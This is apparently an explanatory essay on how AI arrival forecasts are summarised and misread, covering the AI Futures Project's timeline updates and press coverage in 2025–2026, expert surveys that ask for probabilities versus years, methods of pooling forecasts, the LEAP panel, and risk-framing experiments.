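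The project-plan comparison is a good defence of the story's dates, because a reader can check a sequence of named steps more easily than an allowance for unknown delays. It is a weaker defence of the title, which many people would see without reading the story. The author in the forum discussion conceded that pushing for a date between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's would probably have been reasonable.

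### The correction of January 2026

At the end of December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind its forecasts. *AI Futures Model* (2025), which announced the change, opened by reporting that the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one. Several newspapers reported this as a delay to the end of humanity.

The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*, for example, correctly described 2027 as the "most likely year" in the original scenario, but then reported that the new model put automated coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034 without saying which summary number these dates were. It described the change as "about a three-year delay", even though it quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario.

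In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction. Four newspapers, including The Independent and The Guardian, had compared its old mode with the output of the new model at median settings. The Washington Post, whose headline was "The world has a few more years", had also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians. Several papers had also mistaken the default forecast on the group's website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's.

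The next table shows how much the choice of comparison matters. If a forecast gives only a year, it counts as the middle of that year, as in the group's own records.

| Comparison | April 2025 | Around January 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's mode | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |
| Kokotajlo's median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| Lifland's median | 2031 | January 2035 | 3.5 years |
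| Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median | 2027 | December 2030 | 3.5 years |
| Old mode with The Independent's date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |

The medians are for AGI, while the scenario's 2027 date was for AI's rapid self-improvement, so the mixed rows are only approximate. For Kokotajlo, comparing the old mode with the new median gives a longer delay than comparing the two modes or the two medians. The Independent's figure of three years is also longer than either of those, but it doesn't exaggerate how far Lifland's forecast had moved. The three to five years in the group's own announcement came from a model run with Lifland's settings.

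The group accepted some of the blame for not reporting its new mode or its old medians prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. A journalist comparing the group's medians in January 2026 would have had to search for the earlier one, while the earlier mode was in the title of a famous document.

### Median inputs do not always give a median date

The correction separated three statistics that the earlier coverage had mixed up: the modal year, the median arrival date and the "arrival date with median parameters". To find the median arrival date, the group runs its model many times, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values, and takes the middle of the resulting dates. To find the arrival date with median parameters, it runs the model once with every input at its median, which can give a date years away from the median arrival date.

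For example, suppose AGI requires two advances, one after the other. Each takes one, two or six years with equal probability, and the time for one is unrelated to the time for the other. The median for each advance is two years, so a single run at the medians gives four years. But there are nine equally likely combinations, with these totals:

| | Second advance takes 1 year | Second takes 2 years | Second takes 6 years |
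|---|---|---|---|
| First takes 1 year | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| First takes 2 years | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| First takes 6 years | 7 | 8 | 12 |

In order, the totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12, so the median is seven years. AGI arrives within four years only if neither advance is slow, and the chance of that is four in nine.

The error can also go the other way. If either advance would be enough for AGI, a run at the medians gives two years, but the actual median is one year, because at least one advance takes only a year in five of the nine combinations. If both advances are needed and always take the same time as each other, perhaps because both depend on the same supply of chips, the possible totals are 2, 4 and 12 years. The median is then four, the same as in the single run. The group's model assumes that some of its inputs move together in this way, so no simple rule converts one statistic into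 the other.

A single run is still useful for explaining why a forecast changed. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly stronger than full automation of coding, and the new model gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project could divide this five-year difference into causes, which would be much harder to do for the difference between two whole distributions. About two years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development before that milestone. Revised parameter estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and a limited supply of computing power for experiments each added about one year.

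Lifland's own forecasts also differed from the model's. In January 2026, his median for full automation of coding was about 1.5 years later than the model's, because he suspected the model had unknown flaws. His median for AI that matches top experts at virtually everything was about 1.5 years earlier than the model's, because the model left out how AI could speed up chip production and the wider economy. A newspaper that reported the model's date as a person's forecast could therefore give a date that was too early or too late.

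### Kokotajlo's distribution in early 2026

The forecast that Toby Ord described in the Forethought essay was Kokotajlo's. It peaks in 2028, with a 27% chance of arrival by then and a median of 2030. It covers AI that equals or beats the best human experts at almost every kind of mental work, and its 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord also divided the forecast by US presidential terms. The chance of arrival is 28% in the term that ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. The most likely single year falls in the current term, even though arrival is more likely in the next term overall.

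Both statements are correct because the mode depends on bin size. At the start of 2026 the current term had about three years left, so its 28% came to a little over 9% a year. The next term's 35% covers four years, or a little under 9% a year. If the forecast were divided into equal four-year periods from January 2026, with probability spread evenly within each term, the first period would have about 37% and the second about 30%, so the mode would be the first period.

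A campaigner who heard "most likely in 2028" might work only with the current administration, and one who heard "most likely in the next term" might wait for its successor. The cumulative probabilities of 28% by January 2029, 63% by January 2033 and 76% by January 2037 are harder to misread this way.

Kokotajlo had deliberately widened this forecast. In the notes published with the December model, he kept the model's median but moved probability towards both ends, giving about a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of none by 2050. The median alone would not have shown this change. The 6% is also hard to reconcile with Ord's reading of the published curve, which put the 90th percentile after 2050 and so implies at least a 10% chance of no AGI by then. The tail of such a forecast is therefore only a rough estimate.

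### The updates of April and August 2026

The group's later updates use a sequence of milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can automate AI research as a whole and makes human researchers obsolete. In these updates, the group uses "AGI" to mean Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the milestone in the distribution that Ord described.

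| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

By April, both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, reversing about half of the three-year delay The Independent had reported. The main reason was faster progress on a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI. METR estimates how long coding tasks can get before AI fails at them too often, measuring length by the time a human expert takes. Kokotajlo had thought this length doubled every 5.5 months and now thought it doubled every four. He also lowered the task length he expected an Automated Coder to need to handle from three years to one, which removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new pace. The medians for Top-Expert-Dominating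 AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. They assume that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

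This arrival date is calculated from median parameters and is six months later than the median Kokotajlo published in the same update. Some of the gap comes from the full model, which also includes AI accelerating its own development. The date is also sensitive to the inputs. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the same calculation gives November 2027.

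In the August update, two summaries also moved in opposite directions. The group described its timelines as slightly shorter, but a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project blog asked why Kokotajlo's mode had moved from 2027 to 2028, and why his chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 had fallen from 25% to 23%. This is probably because the model now included the time needed to train new AI systems after each improvement in methods. That makes a very rapid jump from an Automated Coder to the later milestones less likely, even if the Automated Coder arrives sooner.

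### How much skew remained

For each of its three authors, the August update gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the arrival of an Automated Coder.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 10th to median | Median to 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 10 months | 2 years 5 months |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 2 years | 21 years |
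| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 2 years 7 months | 40 years 9 months |

All three forecasts are still right-skewed. The upper part of the 80% interval is about three times as long as the lower part for Kokotajlo, slightly below the example curve's ratio of 3.6. It is more than ten times as long for Halstead and almost sixteen times as long for Lifland.

Measured from August 2026, Kokotajlo's median wait is about three times his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is about three times his median. A lognormal curve with a spread of a little under 1 would produce these equal ratios. Lifland's ratios are about 4 and 13, so a lognormal curve that matched the early part of his forecast would badly understate the tail.

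Kokotajlo's and Halstead's forecasts have the same 10th percentile, so someone preparing for the earliest tenth of outcomes can use either. Their medians are only 14 months apart, but their 90th percentiles are almost twenty years apart, so someone planning a long project would have to decide which to believe.

### The update of November 2026

In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029.

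The main new evidence was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speedup. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Their August forecasts had given such a large effect by November a very low probability, less than 4% even with Kokotajlo's settings.

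They tried several ways of turning this evidence into a date. A simple extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the inputs, so here too a run at fixed inputs and a full distribution disagree, though only by two months. They also generated thousands of possible futures with their full model and kept those in which AI was already multiplying progress by 1.7. The median date among these was February 2027. When they also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, because this meant AI's effect had been growing more slowly than in most of the futures they had kept. Extrapolating employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.

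Forecasts within the 35–65% range can have quite different medians. Suppose two forecasters use lognormal curves with spread 1, starting on the day of the update. The forecaster at 65% has a median of August 2027 and a 90th percentile of August 2029, while the forecaster at 35% has a median of July 2028 and a 90th percentile of November 2032. The modal year of both curves is 2027, even though the second forecaster thinks arrival after 2027 is almost twice as likely as arrival before 2028. A tail like the one in Lifland's August forecast would put the 90th percentile much later.

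### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Since August 2026, the group has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Before then the condition was unclear, because the group's supplementary material implied that the forecasts allowed for events such as government intervention, but some authors had assumed there would be none. In November the condition was "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

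To estimate what will actually happen, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. A 20% chance of one that postpones Top-Expert-Dominating AI beyond 2027 would lower the November range from 35–65% to 28–52%. Assuming no slowdown also makes it harder to compare the forecasts with earlier updates, because a forecaster who used to allow for a slowdown and then stopped would report earlier dates without having learned anything new about AI.

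The condition also affects how people can judge the forecast later. Lifland and colleagues called for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, followed by an international agreement. If that happens and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met. But people who remember only the date may count it as a failure. A government considering such a slowdown still needs the conditional forecast to know what would happen if it did nothing.

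### How readers took the numbers

The title of the November update ends with "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The probabilities and the condition are in the text below the title. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist who had written an explainer of METR's report, responded with *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026).

The post correctly reports the range of 35–65%, then summarizes it as "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027." But a forecast of 35%, the lower end of that range, means superintelligence probably won't arrive by then.

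Tadepalli also objects to inferring one milestone from another. METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research. Sceptics often doubt that an AI that is superhuman at research would soon outdo experts in other fields, where it may be slow to collect the data it needs. Someone who accepts this objection could agree with the group about when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive and still expect Top-Expert-Dominating AI much later. A single date for "AGI" would hide that disagreement.

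Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. He thought a plan was bad if it needed AI to arrive after 2027 or if it would fail should AI take longer.

News outlets had made a similar mistake with the mode. The AI Futures Project said that The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had all implied that the authors were confident about 2027. The authors had written two endings partly because they worried about seeming too confident. But both endings follow the same rapid progress in 2027, so neither shows what a late arrival would look like.

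These cases show that professional journalists and well-informed bloggers can turn a mode or a probability into a firm prediction. They don't show how common the mistake is, because the group listed the coverage it objected to and didn't count the articles that got the forecast right. The mode is also only one possible cause of the mistake. Others are that the scenario had a year in its title and an ending in which almost everyone dies, and that the website showed one author's forecast while the press was quoting another.

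Ord believes most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. That is plausible, but it is his impression, not a measurement. Nobody published the same story under the title *AI 2028* or *AI 2031*, so the group's record can't show whether readers would have understood a median better.

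## Expert surveys: asking for a probability or for a year

The AI Futures Project publishes detailed distributions from a handful of people. Surveys reach far more people but ask each for only a few points on their distribution. A survey can ask for the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a given date, or for the date by which it has a given probability of arriving. Both answers describe the same distribution, but AI researchers predict much later arrival when asked for a probability than when asked for a date.

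### The same milestone, asked about in two ways

The main evidence comes from an October 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those contacted. All had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. The main milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", which is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It counts as reached once such machines are feasible, even if nobody uses them.

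Each respondent got one of two forms at random. One form asked for the probability of reaching the milestone within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other asked how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and these are the medians:

| Question asking for a probability | Median answer | Question asking for a year | Median answer |
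|---|---|---|---|
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Years until a 90% chance | 50 |

People who gave probabilities put the 10% point at ten years and the 50% point at forty, twice as far away as people who gave years. After fitting curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues found the same ratio, with a 50% chance after 34 years (2057) for people who gave probabilities and after 17 years (2040) for people who gave years. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the groups should have held similar beliefs, and the difference almost certainly comes from how the question was asked.

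A gap this large can change a decision. Suppose that in 2023 a government could have bought a safeguard for a fifth of the loss it would prevent if the milestone came within ten years. Buying it would make sense only if the chance of that was above 20%. The probability form gives 10%. The year form had no question about ten years, but a lognormal curve through its first two answers gives 26%, so the government should buy the safeguard only if it relies on the year form.

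The effect has appeared in every edition for which AI Impacts has reported it (2016, 2022 and 2023). AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* also reports it among workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, but calls the evidence "modest" and says the group had not seen the bias elsewhere. The effect also appears for narrower milestones. For the job of retail salesperson, people asked for a probability for 2043 gave a median of 50%, while about 85% of those asked for the year with a 50% chance named 2043 or earlier.

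Grace and colleagues write that they don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. Their headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice, which makes comparisons between editions safer than any single date. The combined forecast moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. That 13-year shift is smaller than the 17-year gap between the forms, but it probably reflects a real change of opinion, because both editions combined the forms in the same way. In 2023, even the form with the later forecast gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the combined 37 years of 2022.

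Respondents can express "never" more easily with probabilities than with years. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that the milestone is impossible can give probabilities that reflect this, but can't honestly name a year by which the milestone has a 90% chance of being reached. Some respondents evidently wrote enormous numbers, since the mean answer to that question was about 457,000 years. This problem may distort the 90% answers, but it can't easily explain a gap that already exists at 10%.

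### From three answers to one curve

To combine the forms, AI Impacts first fits a gamma distribution, another right-skewed family of curves that starts at zero, to each person's three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through all three points. In one example from Adamczewski, a respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98%. Even so, the combined forecast barely changed when Adamczewski switched to flexible curves that match all three answers exactly.

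The second step is to average the fitted probabilities at each date. If one researcher gives 60% by 2047 and another gives 40%, the combined curve gives 50%. The curve for everyone who answered gives a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A journalist could truthfully report either point on this curve, but the first suggests an emergency and the second suggests a problem for the next generation.

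Neither number shows how much the researchers disagreed. Among people asked for the chance within ten years, the 15th percentile answer was 0% and the 85th percentile answer was 50%. The band around the average on the survey's chart covers only the uncertainty in that average. It is narrow because the survey had thousands of respondents, and a casual reader may mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski suggests shading the middle half of the individual curves instead.

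The survey also asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is 69 years later than the one for every task, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the median four times as far as asking for probabilities instead of years.

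Grace and colleagues can't explain this gap either, which exceeded sixty years in all three editions. They suggest several possibilities:

- The occupation questions first asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking through real jobs may have brought obstacles to mind.
- Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
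- People may have pictured physical work only when they thought of occupations, or may have forecast when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instruction not to.

Readers mostly see the earlier date. Of the first twenty articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the survey, Adamczewski found that seven reported at least one of these forecasts. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave both. Adamczewski would merge the two questions into one forecast and, instead of giving the median year, say that automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. Giving two points is good advice for any skewed forecast. Merging the questions is more debatable, because a planner who cares about only one of the milestones would not get a separate date for it.

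### Averaging dates or averaging probabilities

Even with only two experts, the combined forecast can vary greatly depending on what one averages. Suppose both forecasts are lognormal with spread 1, and their medians are three and twenty years after January 2027. Averaging the medians gives 11.5 years, or mid-2038.

AI Impacts averages the two probabilities at each date. The first expert gives a 50% chance of arrival before 2030 and the second gives 2.9%, so the pooled chance is 26%. The pooled median is the date at which the two probabilities add up to 100%. With equal spreads, that date is √(3 × 20) = 7.7 years away, in late 2034. The next table compares the two methods, with the years averaged at every percentile in the first column.

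| | Averaging years | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | March 2030 | April 2028 |
| Median | mid-2038 | late 2034 |
| 90th percentile | 2068 | 2073 |
| Chance before 2030 | 9% | 26% |

Averaging years produces another lognormal curve with spread 1, which reflects each expert's uncertainty but not the disagreement between them. On this curve, the probability is just below the 10% threshold for funding the emergency unit considered earlier. If a government thinks the two experts are equally likely to be right, its probability is the average of theirs, 26%, and it should pay for the unit.

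Averaging years also works badly on real answers. In the 2023 survey, the mean answer for the date with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 1,310 years away, because a few huge answers pulled it up. Taking the median respondent at each point avoids this, and gives the same result whether the survey pools years or probabilities. But a median ignores how far the minority is from the middle. When people gave a probability that machines could do every occupation within fifty years, the median was 10% and the mean was 25%. The median describes a typical researcher's view, but a planner who doesn't know which researchers to believe has a better reason to use the mean probability.

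The mean also has a drawback. It barely changes when an expert says 0.1% instead of 1%, even though the expert who says 0.1% is claiming to know far more. Adamczewski discusses averaging the logarithm of the odds instead. In the example with two experts, this gives 15% before 2030 rather than 26%, because the second expert's confident answer counts for more. This method doesn't work for the survey, where many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, because a single such answer would decide the result. Adamczewski prefers the median but has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean.

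### When a percentage is a share of votes

A newer survey caused confusion over whether one of its percentages was a probability. The Forecasting Research Institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, describes a panel of more than 300 experts in computer science, industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

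The first survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks and outcompetes any human software engineer. The moderate scenario falls between the two. The institute announced that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

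However, the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, just as a candidate who is forecast to get 55% of the vote doesn't necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. Bouchard also imagined asking what percentage of volcanologists will say, in 2050, that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Nearly all of them will agree on whether it has, so someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it is 49% likely should answer 0%.

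Those are the right answers for a forecaster who reports the median. A forecaster who reports the mean share would say 51% and 49%, and the answer would be a probability after all. So the dispute partly depends on the scoring function. The blogger titotal reports in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the institute scores this question by squared error, which rewards reporting the mean.

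Even so, the mean share equals the probability only if the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Using Titotal's numbers, suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The mean share is then 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%, while the median share is 20%. If an expert with the same view of the panel gives 23% as the mean share, they must believe that rapid progress has only a 4% chance. If they instead expect 10% of the panel to be wrong in either case, they must believe it has a 16% chance.

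Probably few people did this arithmetic. The question runs to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. The published 23% therefore probably mixes probabilities and predicted votes in unknown proportions.

One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard in a personal capacity, agreed to add that the scenarios were only the "best matching" ones but defended calling the figures probabilities. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, but the institute can score and reward predictions of what the panel will decide. Ezra Karger of the institute added that this question separates a forecaster's own stubbornness from the group's judgement, since someone who would call progress rapid whatever happened can still predict accurately what everyone else will say. Karger also thought the problem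 had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support.

By early December 2025, the institute had nonetheless reworded the result to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Titotal accepted that this was one of eighteen questions and that the institute had good reasons to want questions it could score. Titotal proposed asking for the probability directly and adding a separate question about the panel's verdict. This seems right, since a planner needs the probability and the institute can still score the question about the verdict.

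Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which might have led people to treat it as the minimum. It includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, while the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable, general household robot was mid-2032. The report's author replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Progress in mathematics, at least, has since counted against Bouchard's complaint, because by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, well beyond the slow scenario. Finding out whether the wording influenced the answers would still require a second version of the question.

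### What the panel expected in 2026

The panel's eighth survey, in April and May 2026, asked about AGI itself and used both kinds of question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year, assuming that this happens. The survey defined AGI as a system on the market that beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost.

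This design handles "never" better than the AI Impacts form that asks for years, because a sceptic can give a low probability instead of inventing a distant date. The median expert gave an 80% probability. Assuming it happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The post's heading gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" but leaves out the condition that it happens this century. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't, the probabilities are about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and the median moves to the late 2050s. This calculation is rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different experts. The condition also hides much of the skew, because it excludes every date from 2100 on. Without those dates, the upper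 quartile is 15 years after the median and the lower quartile is 11 years before it.

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's Eli Lifland had a median of mid-2033 for AI that matches top experts, a more demanding milestone. The difference of more than two decades is far too large to come from the choice of summary number, so the forecasters really do disagree.

The same survey shows how a mode can exaggerate a change in opinion. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale twice, nine months apart. Among superforecasters, the level that most often got the highest probability rose one level, from "technology of the decade", like credit cards, to "technology of the century", like electricity, but their average expected rating rose by only 0.39 of a level.

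### How the forecasts have held up

Benjamin Todd, who is also on the panel, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and a forecaster would have done well to assume that whatever they promised in six months would take six to eighteen months.

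| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most panellists: about 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed by May 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
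| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most. One cause of the error was that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. A forecaster in that position has a probability distribution with two humps, one for each trend, and a number between them can be a fair median even though neither trend leads to it. Reporting both humps would have warned readers that a much higher score was quite possible.

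The largest miss was in mathematics. AI Impacts ran its survey again in December 2024, with more than 1,000 researchers. According to Todd, their median date for AI solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. The median alone doesn't show how badly the researchers did, because a forecast with a median of 2054 could still give a fair chance of a solution in 2026. Todd had given a probability, 7% by December 2027, which shows how much the result should have surprised him. In 2025 the median expert on the panel gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve such a problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less.

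Most forecasters did correctly expect no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research, though those forecasters were a different group, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. A single faster trend also explains several of Todd's misses, so the misses amount to fewer independent tests than the table suggests.

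Most of these questions named a date and asked how capable AI would be by then, so they are only indirect evidence about arrival dates. They give some reason to prefer the earlier dates that AI Impacts gets when it asks for years. Because the survey assigned its two question forms at random, one could test this directly by scoring each group's fitted curves on all 39 specific tasks in the survey. The test would have to include the tasks that AI still can't do, because scoring only those it can already do would favour whichever group gave the earlier dates.

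## Experiments on how people respond to dates and probabilities

Experts give different forecasts of AI's arrival depending on how a survey asks for them. Readers may also draw different conclusions from a forecast depending on whether it gives a date or a probability. No published experiment appears to have shown people one AI forecast in several forms, such as a mode, a median and a cumulative probability, and compared their interpretations. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on floods, lotteries and life expectancy, and from one that varied the year in which Americans were told AI would take jobs.

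### One year's risk or thirty years' risk

A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, because 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 0.26. Six online experiments, all with real payoffs, tested whether people protect themselves more when they see a cumulative probability such as this 26%.

In the first experiment, 1,076 people began each round with $95. They could either lose 45 cents for certain or take a 1% chance of losing $45, so the average loss was the same. Half saw the chance of losing in a single play (1%), and the other half saw the chance of losing at least once in 30 plays (26%). Everyone played 15 rounds without knowing the number in advance, and learned after each round whether the gamble had lost. About one participant in a hundred, picked by lottery, received the money from a random round.

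In the first round, people who saw 26% were 11.7 percentage points more likely to choose the certain loss. The effects were in the same direction in the next four experiments, which framed the same kind of choice as a decision about flood insurance and used an invented currency.

| Experiment | People in the comparison | Setting | Increase in protection from showing the 30-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|
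| 1 | 1,076 | Abstract gamble | 11.7 points |
| 2 | 2,076 | Flood insurance | 15.2 points |
| 3 | 1,051 | Flood losses carry over to later rounds | 12.5 points |
| 4 | 1,019 | Residents of flood-prone US counties | 5.7 points |
| 5 | 1,081, in five groups | Several different periods | 17.3 points |

The effect was smallest among people who faced a real flood risk. That may be because 72% of those who saw only the annual chance already bought insurance, about ten percentage points more than in the two earlier experiments.

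The effect generally lasted for all 15 rounds. In the first experiment, both groups shifted towards the gamble by about one percentage point per round, so the gap between them stayed the same. In the flood-prone sample, however, many insured participants dropped their cover after seeing a flood in round 4, and the 30-year number made no useful difference until after round 11. This is good evidence that experience doesn't quickly cancel the effect, although 15 rounds in one sitting can't closely reproduce 15 years of waiting.

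Lengthening the period beyond five years had almost no further effect on purchases. In the fifth experiment, showing people a 5% chance over 5 years instead of the annual 1% raised first-round purchases by 14.1 points. The increase was 16.0 points for 10% over 10 years, 17.3 points for 26% over 30 years and 16.8 points for 87% over 200 years. The differences among the four were not statistically significant.

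The sixth experiment separated the size of the probability from the length of the period. Each of 2,303 people saw a probability between 1% and 87%, over either 10 or 200 years, and decided once whether to buy insurance. Over 10 years, people who saw 63% were roughly 42 percentage points more likely to buy it than people who saw 1%. Over 200 years, the same increase in probability raised purchases by only 21 points. People were less sensitive to the probability when the period was long, though the difference was statistically significant only at 63%.

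For probabilities below 50%, the length of the period made little difference to whether people bought one year of cover. They bought at similar rates when the chance was 26% over 10 years (about 3% a year) and when it was 26% over 200 years (about 0.15% a year), although the annual risk was twenty times as high in the first case.

If readers of AI forecasts behave the same way, they will respond mainly to the percentage and too little to the date. A writer could then make the example curve sound urgent by quoting its 81% chance of arrival by the end of 2045, or not urgent by quoting its 16% chance before 2030.

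Buying more protection is not always a better decision. In the third experiment, some people faced a premium of nearly three times the average loss. Fewer of them bought insurance than at the fair price, but showing the 30-year chance increased purchases by about as much. Some of these buyers may have been cautious people who now understood the risk, while others may have mistaken 26% for something closer to an annual chance.

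In the fourth experiment, one group saw both the 1% annual chance and the 26% chance over 30 years. Averaged over all rounds, this group bought insurance 3 percentage points more often than people who saw only the annual chance, and 2.2 points less often than people who saw only the 30-year chance. This suggests that both explanations, better understanding and misreading, are partly right. The experimenters chose this analysis after seeing the data, so the result needs to be tested again.

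Describing a risk over a shorter period can make it seem larger. *How to make a risk seem riskier* describes an experiment by Chandran and Menon in which people rated the risk of mononucleosis higher when the message used "every day" than when it used "every year", perhaps because a day feels closer and more concrete. In *Effects of risk framing on earthquake risk perception*, Henrich, McClure and Crozier (2015) compared five logically equivalent descriptions of the earthquake risk to an imaginary city, including 1,600 deaths in 500 years and a 10% chance of 1,600 deaths in 50 years. They concluded that frequencies over a lifetime help people recognise the risk, which is a reason to choose a period that is meaningful to the reader.

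### An average wait or an annual chance

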